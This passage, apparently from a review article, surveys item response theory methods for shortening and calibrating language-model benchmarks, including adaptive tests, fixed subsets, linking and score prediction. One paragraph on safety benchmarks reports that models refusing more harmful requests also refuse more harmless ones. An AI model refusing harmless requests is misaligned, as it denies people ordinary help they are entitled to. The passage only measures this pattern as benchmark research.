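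A person also has to check the generated questions. One published example asks for the formula that relates a reaction's rate constant to temperature, and two of its four options are the same, correct formula. A model that picked the one not marked as correct would lose the point. The generator saves the work of drafting questions, but several models still have to answer them to get an accurate difficulty.

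### Using the probability behind an answer

A tester can try to learn more from each answer instead of reducing the number of items that need answers. A language model choosing between options A, B, C and D assigns a probability to each. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.95 and one that gives it 0.40 may both choose it, and they then get the same right-or-wrong score.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, put this probability, q, into the 2PL in place of the usual 1 or 0. The fit maximises

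Σ [q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P)]

If q is always 0 or 1, this is the ordinary log-likelihood, so one fit can combine models whose probabilities are available with models for which only the answers are available.

In simulations with 100 items, the researchers started with 100 subjects who gave right-or-wrong answers. Adding 50 subjects with probabilities improved the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. But when the researchers started with 100 subjects with probabilities and added subjects with right-or-wrong answers, the estimates at first got worse, because the fit gave the noisier right-or-wrong answers the same weight as the probabilities.

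*Item Response Scaling Laws* reports a simulation in which a similar method, Beta-IRT, recovered Rasch difficulties with an error below 0.05 from only two simulated subjects. Truong and colleagues say that right-or-wrong answers need at least 64. Two subjects were enough because the simulation assumed very little noise. Each simulated probability differed from the Rasch curve by only about 0.01, which at a probability of 0.7 changes the implied difficulty by about 0.05. Measuring a success rate that precisely from right-or-wrong answers would take roughly 2,000 attempts by the same model at the same question.

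Real models probably don't follow the curve so closely. Suppose two questions are equally difficult for models in general, but one model knows only the first answer and gives the right answers probabilities of 0.98 and 0.05. Its probabilities scatter almost as widely as right and wrong answers would, so they add little information about the items. Takayama and Shimizu note that they chose the noise in their simulation rather than estimating it from real models. The saving of half the subjects is therefore a result about simulated data, and a tester should check it on a real response matrix by comparing fits to separate halves of the models.

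The method needs the probability of each answer option, which many commercial services don't provide. It also needs a model that answers immediately, because a reasoning model writes at length before it answers and no single probability describes its chance of being right. The tester can instead ask the same question many times and use the share of right answers, but 20 attempts cost 20 times as much and still leave an error of about 0.1 when the true share is 0.7.

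The two kinds of response can also give different estimates of a model's ability. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.6 on every question, its accuracy is 100 per cent but its average probability is 60 per cent. When Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard with right-or-wrong results from HELM, the HELM results tended to give higher ability estimates for the 22 models in both collections. Most of the 6,544 models had probabilities, so adding 57 models with only right-or-wrong results, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3, was useful mainly for placing those models on the scale.

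### Linking new items to an old scale

A response matrix can have many empty cells and still support a good fit, because the likelihood is computed only from the answers that exist. Krsteski and Meyer fitted a Rasch model to 502 agents and 7,266 tasks with results for only about a tenth of the possible pairs. The answers must overlap, however. If one group of models takes only benchmark A and another takes only benchmark B, the data can't show whether the first group is stronger or its benchmark is easier.

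Shared items can supply the overlap. Suppose a tester calibrated a bank last year and now gives 50 of its items, along with 200 new ones, to a group of new models. A separate Rasch fit to the new answers gives the 50 old items an average difficulty of −1.0, but their average on last year's scale was 0.5. Adding 1.5 to all the new abilities and difficulties puts them on the old scale. In the 2PL the tester also has to match the scale's unit. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) says testers commonly do this by finding the conversion that brings the two sets of item curves closest together. The paper also proposes a way to update a bank without refitting the old data, but this saves little for language models because fitting costs so much less than collecting answers.

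Linking fails if the shared items have changed. If the 50 old items have leaked into training data and now look 0.5 easier than they should, the conversion will overestimate every new model's ability by 0.5. The shared items don't have to be perfectly stable, but the tester should check whether a few have changed in difficulty much more than the rest. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a fixed set of anchor items to define a Rasch scale for later items, and warns that the set estimates a model's ability poorly if the model is much stronger or weaker than those used to calibrate the set.

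Shared subjects work in the same way, as they did when Li and colleagues calibrated a bank in separate parts. Shabtay, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *LiveXiv*, use them to keep a changing benchmark affordable. LiveXiv tests models that can read images, with automatically written questions about figures and tables in recent scientific papers. Each new version has thousands of new questions, so that models can't have memorised them, and a fair ranking would normally require testing every old model again. The researchers avoid this as follows:

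1. Test all the models on the first version and fit a Rasch model.
2. When a new version appears, pick a few old items whose difficulties are spread evenly from the 5th to the 95th percentile.
3. For each of these items, find the old model with the largest P(1 − P), which is the one whose ability is closest to the item's difficulty. If two are about equally close, take the cheaper.
4. Test these old models and any new ones on the new version.
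5. Refit the Rasch model to all the answers collected so far, and predict every other model's score as its average chance of success on the new items.

The second step assumes that the new questions are about as difficult as the old ones. Retesting three to five of the 19 old models, instead of all of them, means running about 75 to 85 per cent fewer. Shabtay and colleagues found that this was generally enough to predict the overall scores and the ranking, but that predictions for a single scientific field were less accurate.

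That difference makes sense because, with answers from five models, the estimated difficulty of a single item has a standard error of about 1, as large as the typical spread between items. Over thousands of items these errors mostly cancel, so the predicted average can be accurate, but the individual difficulties would be almost useless for an adaptive test. Errors that come from the retested models do not cancel. If the new version happens to be 0.2 units of ability harder for those few models than for others, every untested model that would score about 50 per cent gets a predicted score 5 points too low.

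Coding agents rarely overlap at all, because each leaderboard tends to list different combinations of a language model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. Ge and colleagues therefore split an agent's ability into two parts:

θ = θ(language model) + θ(scaffold)

The same language model often appears on several leaderboards with different scaffolds, which is enough to link the leaderboards. For new combinations of a known model and a known scaffold, the predictions on SWE-bench Verified had an AUC of 0.930, compared with 0.949 for a fit that included the new agent's own answers. The sum also provides a starting estimate for an adaptive test. Before the new agent had attempted any task, this estimate was as accurate as one based on about ten random tasks, but the advantage disappeared after about 40 tasks. A run of the full benchmark costs $350 to $500,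 so ten tasks cost roughly $7 to $10. The method can't estimate the ability of a new language model, and it will fail if a developer trains a model to work with one particular scaffold.

Linking can also join whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, uses published scores to put many benchmarks and models on a single scale, so models that never took the same test can be compared. This requires no new model answers, but because the scale describes whole benchmarks rather than individual items, it can't be used to select items for an adaptive test within a benchmark.

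### Cheap stand-in subjects

A tester who needs many subjects for calibration can look for cheaper ones. Lalor, Wu and Yu had paid crowd workers to calibrate sentence pairs, but in 2019 they replaced the workers with what they called artificial crowds. According to Truong and colleagues, deep neural networks generated the response matrix. The partly trained models that Vania and colleagues used were also cheap subjects.

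More recent work uses language models to imitate people of different abilities. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to predict how students at several levels of ability would answer a multiple-choice question. The predicted chances of success at each level form the question's curve, even if no student has seen the question.

When language models imitate human respondents, their answers can be too regular. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared generated and human answers to rating-scale items about using computers and mobile devices. The rank correlations between generated and human item difficulties were 0.79 and 0.68, but each was based on only seven items. The difficulties estimated from generated answers spanned about twice the range of those from human answers.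 For most items, the generated answers also fit the Rasch model more closely than chance variation should allow. A tester who used them for calibration would probably get the order of the items roughly right but the spacing wrong, and would be too confident in the results.

Calibrating items on small language models instead of large ones is much cheaper, but small models can't rank the difficulty of items they all fail, and many variants of one small model may provide only as much information as a few independent subjects. A sensible compromise is to calibrate the easy and medium items on small models and spend the remaining budget on testing strong models on the hard ones.

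### One item bank for a whole series of models

Developers often want to know how a model's performance will grow before they pay to train a large version. A scaling law is a formula that predicts this from results on smaller versions. The usual method fits separate curves for each kind of model and each benchmark. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong and colleagues calibrate the items once and share them across all the models. Each kind of model then needs only two numbers, α and β, to relate its ability to C, the computation used in training:

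θ = α log C + β

The predicted score on a benchmark is the average 2PL chance of success over its items at that ability.

The researchers tested this on models trained on 25 different mixtures of data, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They wanted to predict from the smaller models which mixtures would give the best results at the largest size. They calibrated on five mixtures, using the probabilities the models gave to the right answers, and gave each checkpoint from the other 20 an adaptive test of 50 questions per benchmark. On four of the ten benchmarks, the new method ranked the mixtures more reliably than the other methods they tried. On three, including MMLU, it matched the best conventional method. It found no useful trend on the remaining three (BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande), which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety among the items. The difficulties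 in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had a standard deviation of only 0.19, compared with 0.55 in the harder part of ARC.

The paper reports a 99.9 per cent reduction in questions, which compares 50 questions with the total of 37,682. But each checkpoint answered 50 questions on each of ten benchmarks, or 500 in all, so the reduction was 98.7 per cent. Calibration on a fifth of the mixtures took about a fifth of the full response matrix, or some 50 million answers. Counting those, the whole study would need about 79 per cent fewer answers than complete testing. The 98.7 per cent reduction applies only to someone who already has the calibration data, as these researchers did.

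With a shared scale, evaluators can also predict a model's results on items it has never attempted. Truong and colleagues estimated abilities from the easier half of each benchmark and used them to predict scores on the harder half, generally with small errors. The harder items still had to be calibrated on other models, and the researchers caution that difficulties may not carry over to a different prompt or testing procedure.

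The same approach can predict how often a model succeeds if it gets many attempts at a question. If its chance on one attempt is p, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

so a chance of 2 per cent becomes 87 per cent after 100 attempts. The difficulty lies in measuring small values of p. A model with a 0.5 per cent chance will fail all of its first 50 attempts about 78 per cent of the time, and a plain estimate would then predict that it never succeeds. An item response model can do better because other models' answers show that the question is hard but solvable. In a trial with 12 models and 120 questions, 50 attempts per question gave more accurate curves with this method than with the plain estimate for nearly every combination of model and benchmark. However, the researchers had removed the questions with extremely low success rates, and those have the most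 effect on the result when the number of attempts is very large.

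## Do simpler ways of shortening a benchmark work as well?

An adaptive test gives each model different items. A simpler alternative is to choose a fixed subset of perhaps 100 items and give it to every model. All the items can then run at the same time, and anyone can repeat the test. The difficulty is choosing items that represent the rest of the benchmark and estimating a model's full score from its answers to them.

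### How fixed subsets work

The easiest method is to draw items at random and report the share answered correctly. A stratified draw takes the same number from each part of the benchmark, such as each of MMLU's 57 subjects, so that no part is missing. Neither method needs answers from previously tested models.

The other methods learn from source models, whose answers to the whole benchmark the tester already has. *Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that many pairs of items are redundant. Models that are confident of the right answer to one tend to be confident of the right answer to the other. The method measures this correlation for every pair of items and picks a few items, the anchor points, so that every other item correlates strongly with at least one of them. An anchor point that stands for 8 per cent of the benchmark gets 8 per cent of the weight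 in the score. A second version fits a straight line from each anchor point to each item it stands for, and uses the lines to predict the tested model's confidence on the items it was not given.

On SST-2, a benchmark for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, 30 anchor points were enough to predict Falcon-7B's answers to the other 842 items with 92 per cent agreement. Across 87 combinations of model and prompt, up to 30 anchor points ranked the models more accurately than randomly chosen items did. However, these were all classification tasks, and the method requires the probability a model gives to the right answer.

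Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, use an item response model instead. They fit a 2PL with several abilities to the right and wrong answers of the source models, group items with similar parameters, and keep the item nearest the centre of each group. A new model answers these items, usually 100 per benchmark. The software estimates its abilities and fills in the remaining items with their predicted chances of success, as Li and colleagues later did in their adaptive test. This estimate, called p-IRT, is wrong when the item response model fits badly, so a second version, gp-IRT, mixes it with the weighted score on the subset:

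estimate = λ × (score on the subset) + (1 − λ) × (p-IRT estimate),  with λ = b² / (v/n + b²)

Here b is the typical error of the p-IRT predictions, v is the variance of a single item's score, and n is the number of items. If b is 0.03, v is 0.2 and n is 100, then λ is 0.31 for random items, so the item response model gets most of the weight. For grouped items, Polo and colleagues divide v by 4 because they assume these items represent the benchmark better, which raises λ to 0.64.

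With 100 items, this method estimated the MMLU accuracy of newly released models to within 1.9 percentage points on average. A random sample would need about 400 items to be that accurate, assuming the models get around 65 per cent right. The subset worked nearly as well on 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology and finance, whereas grouping items directly by which models got them right did clearly worse. A preliminary adaptive version had a lower error than the fixed subset on MMLU but took more than five minutes to run. The software is probably to blame for the slowness, since choosing items takes little arithmetic.

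Metabench also uses item response theory, but it filters items by how much information they provide. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports that it keeps 3 per cent of the items across six benchmarks. A fixed list like this one has to provide information at every ability that testers care about, whereas an adaptive test needs it only near the ability of the model taking the test. The fixed list must therefore include items that are too easy or too hard for any particular model.

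### Sorting the items by difficulty

Sort & Search takes the idea of difficulty to its extreme. Prabhu, Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Lifelong Model Evaluation in an Era of Rapid Progress*, assume that there is one order of difficulty for all models, and that each model gets everything right up to some point and everything wrong after it. The method works as follows:

1. Sort the items by how many source models got them right.
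2. Give the new model a sample of items spaced evenly along this order.
3. Go through its answers from easy to hard, adding 1 for each right answer and subtracting 1 for each wrong one. The threshold is the point where the running total is highest.
4. Predict that the model gets every item before the threshold right and every item after it wrong.

Suppose a model answers ten sampled items and gets the first five, the eighth and the tenth right. The running total peaks at 5, after the fifth item, so the estimated accuracy is 50 per cent. The model got seven of the ten right, but the method treats the two late successes as exceptions.

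Prabhu and colleagues tested this on two collections of 1.69 million and 1.98 million images, with about 31,000 image classifiers. Giving each new classifier about 2,000 images instead of the whole collection reduced the computation from 180 GPU days to 5 GPU hours. The 5 hours appear to cover only the new classifiers' answers. Sorting the images also required answers from 6,000 of the 31,250 classifiers for the first collection and 50 of 167 for the second. If all classifiers need about the same computation, collecting the answers used for sorting took roughly 39 GPU days, so computation falls by a factor of close to 900 only when those answers already exist.

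They argue that anchor points and tinyBenchmarks can't handle collections of this size, because comparing every item with every other takes memory proportional to the square of the number of items. They estimate well over 10 terabytes for a million items. This applies to anchor points, which use a matrix of correlations between all pairs, but it doesn't seem to apply to tinyBenchmarks, whose clustering method, k-means, compares each item only with the centres of the groups. The full matrix is also manageable for most language model benchmarks, taking about 0.8 gigabytes for MMLU's 14,000 items.

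The study did not test language models, so its results may not carry over to them. With 100 sampled images, Sort & Search mispredicted about 15 to 17 per cent of individual outcomes. Beyond about 1,000 images, a larger sample hardly reduced the error, because the classifiers don't all follow the same order of difficulty. Guessing would add to the error. If a language model answers the easiest 60 per cent of a four-option test correctly and guesses the rest, its accuracy is about 70 per cent, but the threshold falls at 60 per cent. An item response model can avoid this error because its curves allow for some success on hard items.

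### Do small IRT subsets make scores noisier?

Developers often use benchmarks to compare two ways of training a model, which requires scores that are stable as well as right on average. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models of 7 billion parameters that differed only in the random numbers used to start the training. Any difference between their scores is noise to someone comparing training data. They calculated the standard deviation of the ten scores at each of 21 checkpoints and averaged the results, then did the same with the 100-item subsets from tinyBenchmarks.

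The first three columns of figures show their results in percentage points. The last column is a rough upper limit on the spread that 100 random items would give. If luck on individual items caused all of the spread on the full benchmark of N items, the spread on 100 items would be √(N/100) times as large. If real differences between the ten models caused some of it, the increase would be smaller.

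| Benchmark | Full benchmark | 100 items, plain score | 100 items, gp-IRT | Limit for 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.86 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | 0.41 | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| HellaSwag | 0.21 | 2.06 | 2.42 | 2.1 |

On HellaSwag, the subset made the noise about ten times as large. When Madaan and colleagues compared 70 finished models, the subsets reversed the order of up to 12 per cent of pairs, more often among the better models. They concluded that the subsets estimate a single model's score well but are risky for comparing models, and wrote of the "false promise" of item response theory for language models.

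The data support the warning about comparisons, but they don't show that item response theory causes the problem, because the experiment compared 100 chosen items only with the full benchmark, not with 100 random items. By the rough limit in the table, most of the extra noise is what we would expect from any test of 100 items. Only the gp-IRT result on HellaSwag is above the limit, and only slightly.

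Hofmann and colleagues replied a year later under the heading "The False False Promise of Item Response Theory". They had also tested several fixed subsets on the training checkpoints from their comparison with random items. The table gives the same two measures, rank distance on a related benchmark and roughness of the training curve. Lower is better for both.

| Fixed subset | Items per benchmark | Rank distance, fixed | Rank distance, adaptive | Roughness, fixed | Roughness, adaptive |
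|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| Anchor points | 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 30.5 | 6.1 |
| metabench | 143 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 17.9 | 5.5 |

This study did include a test of 100 random items scored by accuracy. Its roughness was 19.8, so tinyBenchmarks made the training curves rougher than a random test of the same length. Hofmann and colleagues took this to confirm that fixed IRT subsets increase variance. They attributed the increase to the fixed choice of items rather than to item response theory itself, because their adaptive test also used the theory and had by far the smoothest curves.

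The two studies measured different kinds of variance. Madaan and colleagues measured the spread between training runs at the same point in training, while Hofmann and colleagues measured the jumps between successive checkpoints of a single run. Ten runs could each have a smooth score curve on a test and still score differently from one another. Hofmann and colleagues' reply followed only one run of each model, so it doesn't show that adaptive testing reduces the spread between runs that Madaan and colleagues objected to.

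The studies agree more closely on another measure, the rank correlation between a model's score and its progress through training, although they used different correlation coefficients. In the first study, cutting the full HellaSwag benchmark to 100 items reduced this correlation from 0.99 to 0.84, or to 0.80 with gp-IRT. In the second, the average over six benchmarks was 0.69 for tinyBenchmarks, 0.79 for metabench and 0.85 for adaptive tests of the same lengths. Adaptive selection therefore seems to help developers see steady progress within a training run.

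Adaptive testing helps much less with predicting ranks on a related benchmark. Metabench was almost as good as the adaptive test (8.7 against 8.6), and tinyBenchmarks was not far behind. Anchor points did no better than random items scored by accuracy. A developer who wants to rank models and has a good fixed subset with IRT scoring would gain little by making the test adaptive.

A shortened benchmark can estimate every model's score fairly well and still put close models in the wrong order, so average error in the score is not enough to judge it by. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) estimates how likely a small subset is to order two models the same way as the full benchmark. Testers choosing between training methods should check this probability before relying on a subset.

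### What happens when the new models are stronger?

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), is the broadest comparison of ways to predict a full score. They tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with answers from at least 84 models. Every method could use all the source models' answers but only 50 from each new model.

In the first experiment, the source models were a random three quarters of the models and the new models were the rest, so the two groups were similar. In the second, the source models were the weakest half and the new models were the strongest 30 per cent, which is closer to what testers face when a developer releases a better model. The table gives the average error in percentage points over the 19 benchmarks.

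| Method | How it picks the 50 items | How it estimates the full score | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random average | At random | Share of right answers | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random plus regression | At random | Regression on the 50 answers | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Random search | Best of 10,000 random draws | Regression on the 50 answers | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| PCA | At random | Patterns shared by the source models | 3.7 | 14.9 |
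| AIPW | At random | Share of right answers, corrected for the draw | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Lasso | Regression that may use only 50 items | The same regression | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Double-Optimize | Numerical optimisation | Regression | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| Anchor points, weighted | Clustering | Weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anchor points, predictor | Clustering | Regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| p-IRT | Clustering | Item response model | 3.5 | 5.1 |
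| gp-IRT | Clustering | Item response model and weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 |

On models similar to the source models, a regression on 50 random items beat nearly all the more elaborate methods. The regression learns from the source models how answers to those items relate to the full score. Searching through 10,000 random draws for the best 50 items reduced the error only from 2.9 to 2.7 points. How the tester used the answers therefore mattered much more than which items were chosen. This agrees with the adaptive testing results, where better scoring accounted for most of the gain in predicting ranks.

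On stronger models, the same regression missed by 13.6 points, about three times the error of a plain average. Adding items helped little. With 200 items, the regression's error was still 11.1 points, while that of the plain average fell to 2.0. A regression fitted to weak models probably pulls its estimates for strong models towards the scores typical of weak ones. None of the older methods beat the plain average overall. The methods based on item response theory did much better than the regressions, and gp-IRT nearly matched the average (4.7 points against 4.6). One likely reason is that an ability estimate can be higher than those of all the source models. Another is that gp-IRT gives some weight to the score itself.

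AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, was the only method with a lower average error than random sampling in both experiments. For each new model, it uses the 50 answers to learn how that model's success on an item depends on which source models got the item right. It then uses these predictions only to correct for an unusually easy or hard draw:

estimate = share right + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for the unseen items − average prediction for the seen items)

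Suppose a model gets 70 per cent of 50 items right, and the predictions average 66 per cent on those items and 60 per cent on the rest of a very large benchmark. The 50 items seem to be about 6 points easier than the rest, so AIPW lowers the estimate to 64 per cent. If the predictions are useless, the two averages will usually be close and the estimate will stay near 70. AIPW therefore avoids the large errors of the regressions, but its gain is also limited. On stronger models, it reduced the error by 12.6 per cent with 50 items and by only 2.3 per cent with 200.

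Zhang and colleagues also write that random sampling with twice as many items beats every other method, even on similar models. Their averages support this for stronger models but not for similar ones. For stronger models, a plain average over 100 random items had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for the best method with 50 items. For similar models, the plain average over 100 items had an error of 3.3 points, while three methods with 50 items had errors of 2.7 to 3.0.

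None of the 11 methods was adaptive. Each gave all the new models in a trial the same 50 items, and p-IRT and gp-IRT used item response theory only to group items and estimate scores. So the study can't show whether an adaptive test would have done better. But an adaptive test that reports an estimated benchmark score has to estimate how a model would do on the items it wasn't given, the same way p-IRT does, so it could make similar errors on models stronger than those used for calibration.

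The results also help explain why Polo and colleagues were more optimistic. They tested their subsets on newer models, which are not always much stronger than older ones. Zhang and colleagues made sure that every new model was better than every source model.

### Choosing the best of several random subsets

If random items are so hard to beat, one could try to avoid only the unlucky draws. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, show that most random subsets give small errors but a few give very large ones. This is because language models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. When a subset happens to be too easy, nearly every model's score is too high. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the error they all share is

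s = c × σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

where M is the number of models, σ is the standard deviation of a single item's score, and c is about one over the square root of the number of items when the benchmark is much larger than the subset. Testing more models makes the second term under the root vanish but leaves ρ untouched. With 100 items, a σ of 0.46 and a ρ of 0.4, the shared error is about 2.9 points, however many models take the test.

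Their method, BestRand, looks for a subset with a small shared error:

1. Draw a random pool four times as large as the subset.
2. Give the whole pool to five probe models and record their average scores.
3. Draw 128 random subsets from the pool. The probe models have already answered these items, so this takes no new answers.
4. Keep the subset on which the probe models' scores are closest to their averages for the pool, and give it to all the models.

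Ling and colleagues compared the methods on 70 benchmarks. The first three columns of figures show the average error, in percentage points, over subsets of 2 to 50 per cent of each benchmark. The last column shows the results of a separate test, in which they built the subset using older models and evaluated newer ones on it.

| Method | Text | Images and text | Agents | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
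| Random | 3.47 | 3.24 | 6.14 | 2.01 |
| Anchor points | 6.52 | 6.53 | 8.26 | 8.23 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.65 | 3.40 | 6.27 | 2.27 |
| BestRand | 2.92 | 2.87 | 5.43 | 1.73 |

BestRand was also better than random sampling when the probe models were weak and the new models strong (1.74 against 2.02). It avoids the failure that Zhang and colleagues found because it uses the probe models only to choose items, and the reported score is still the plain share of right answers.

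The table's comparison is unfair to the other methods because each had only five source models to learn from. Polo and colleagues trained tinyBenchmarks on about 300. When Ling and colleagues used hundreds or thousands of source models, the best of the other methods did as well as BestRand. The table is therefore most relevant to a new or private benchmark on which few models have been tested.

BestRand's gain over random sampling is also modest compared with the cost of its probes. On the text benchmarks, subsets of 2 per cent had an average error of 6.27 points with BestRand and 7.37 with random sampling. By the square-root rule, drawing 38 per cent more random items would give the same improvement. For a 100-item subset, that means 38 extra answers per model, whereas the five probe models must give 2,000 answers in total, 400 each. If all answers cost the same, BestRand saves money only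 after about 53 models have taken the test. It breaks even much sooner if the probe models are cheap or their answers already exist.

### Predicting whole benchmarks

Developers now report results on dozens of benchmarks, and a tester could skip some of them entirely. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected the published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Fewer than a quarter of the possible scores existed. Their program, BenchPress, fills in the others. It puts percentage scores on a logit scale, which stretches the differences near 0 and 100, and predicts each score as

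overall level + model's strength + benchmark's easiness + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

where u₁ and u₂ describe the model and v₁ and v₂ describe the benchmark. This is much like an item response model with several abilities, but with whole benchmarks as the items. Two such products predicted hidden scores better than one or more than two.

When the researchers hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points. That is about as accurate as a test of 50 random items, which has a median error of about 4.5 points for a model that gets 65 per cent right, but the prediction needs no new answers on that benchmark. The predictions ranked two models correctly 84 per cent of the time, and 92 per cent of the time if their true scores were at least five points apart.

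The researchers also simulated the release of 27 new models, each time using only scores from models released earlier and some of the new model's own. The typical error was 9.2 points with one of the new model's scores, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures understate the error because they count each known score as a prediction with no error. If a model has 25 published scores and the program is given ten, 40 per cent of the errors are automatically zero. The finding that five well-chosen benchmarks predict the rest to within 3.93 points has the same problem, and the researchers also chose those five using the same data on which they measured the error.

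Such predictions are good enough to decide which benchmarks to run first. They are a poor replacement for running a benchmark whose result matters, because they will miss it when a model is unexpectedly good or bad at one kind of task. Zeng and Papailiopoulos add that a real run can show where a model fails and whether it may have seen the test data. BenchPress can be combined with any method that shortens individual benchmarks, including an adaptive test.

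### When is one shared list better?

Testing models on the same items makes them easier to compare directly. Suppose two models would each get about 70 per cent of a benchmark right, and each answers 100 random items. If they answer different items, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 6.5 points. If they answer the same items and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 4.6 points, because an unusually easy set of items raises both scores. Matching that precision with different items would take twice as many items per model. The error that BestRand is meant to reduce is shared by both models, so it largely cancels when they are compared, although it still affects the estimate of each model's score.

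An adaptive test loses much of this benefit because models of different ability get different items. If the estimated difficulties of the harder items are wrong, the error affects only the stronger models' scores. With a shared list, anyone can also see which items one model solved and another missed.

A fixed list is also easier to audit. Experts can check 100 items for wrong answer keys and unclear wording before any model takes the test, whereas an adaptive test may draw on any of several thousand. A developer who disputes a result can run the same items again. With an adaptive test, one changed answer may change which items follow in a rerun, and the developer would need the item bank, its parameters and the selection software to check the result. These checks matter most when a score has consequences, for example if a regulator or customer requires a minimum result.

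Fixed lists also avoid the delays that adaptive testing causes with long agent tasks and human graders. A random fixed list suits new benchmarks because it needs no source models.

The main drawback of a fixed list is that it measures some models poorly. A list that separates average models well may have few items hard enough for the best ones, and this problem grows as models improve. Developers can also train on 100 published items, on purpose or by accident, more easily than on a bank of thousands. Testers can reduce both problems by keeping the list private until the results are out and drawing a new one for each round of tests, with some shared items to link the rounds.

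## Do the assumptions hold for language models, including new ones?

An adaptive test relies on more assumptions than a count of right answers on a fixed list, which needs very few. It assumes that one ability explains a model's answers, that answers to different items are otherwise unrelated, that an item is equally hard for all models of the same ability, and that item properties estimated on old models also apply to new ones. None of these assumptions holds exactly for people either. The size of the resulting errors matters to a tester because the stated standard error usually leaves them out.

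### Is one ability enough?

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities behind many correlated scores, to 156 models' results on ten well-known benchmarks. A single factor explained 75 per cent of the variance. Krumdick and colleagues found that one factor explained almost 70 per cent in their much larger set of tasks, with signs of two smaller factors. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that this is because all these models first learn to predict Internet text, a skill that may dominate everything they do later. The models also differ enormously in size, which probably matters too.

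Safety benchmarks are less uniform. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed models' abilities on their eight benchmarks, one factor explained only 47 per cent of the variance and three explained 77 per cent. One of the three was strictness. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, loaded on this factor in the opposite direction from HarmBench. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness (a correlation of 0.01), so a single "safety ability" would hide how models differ on each.

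Hofmann and colleagues illustrate the damage clearly with Amber-6.7B, a model that gets worse at TruthfulQA as its training proceeds. When they fitted a single ability to all six of their benchmarks, the model's estimated ability on TruthfulQA rose during training, because the fit gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. They therefore fitted a separate ability for each benchmark. They used only one per benchmark because they found no consistent gain from allowing more.

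One ability per benchmark can still miss a lot. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. Their latent space item response model (LSIRM) gives every model and every item a position on a map and adds the distance between them to the Rasch model:

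log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b − distance between model and item

On the map, a model does better than its ability predicts on nearby items and worse on distant ones. Items from the same task often separated by whether the correct answer was "Yes" or "No", whereas the map would have no pattern if one ability were enough to explain the models' answers.

The most extreme case was Web of Lies, a task about who is telling the truth. The model BgGPT got all 122 items with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong, as it would if it always chose "Yes". Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. An IRT model with a single ability and positive discriminations can't account for both results, because the more able language model should have at least as good a chance of getting each item right.

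This affects rankings. When Luo and colleagues removed the part of each score that they attributed to a tendency to do well on particular answers, the median model moved 61 places. A version of Phi-3-mini fell from 396th to 814th and a version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 344th to 97th, although they had got nearly the same number of items right (3,253 and 3,239). On 2,158 items only one of the two was right, which is about as often as two equally able models would disagree if P(1 − P) averaged 0.19.

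The new ranking isn't necessarily right. In a separate test with 18 models, Luo and colleagues found that a similar adjustment for answer labels lowered the ranking's correlation with one that didn't use labels from 0.98 to 0.90. A safer response is to balance the test by correct answer, as one would by topic. An adaptive test made up mostly of questions whose correct answer is "No" will underrate BgGPT and overrate Hebrew-Gemma, even if its standard error is small.

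### Are answers to different items independent?

Li and colleagues checked local independence with a statistic called Q3. For each model and item, they took the gap between the actual answer and the predicted chance, u − P. Q3 is the correlation between two items' gaps across all the models, and it should be close to zero under local independence. After they adjusted for the average, the share of item pairs with Q3 above 0.20 ranged from 0.2 per cent on GSM8K to 2.1 per cent on TruthfulQA. They conclude that the assumption holds reasonably well and attribute the exceptions to shared templates or topics.

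Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) are more worried. In *AI Cartography*, they fitted six arrangements of abilities to the answers of over 4,000 models on a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and found that all six left some dependence between items unexplained.

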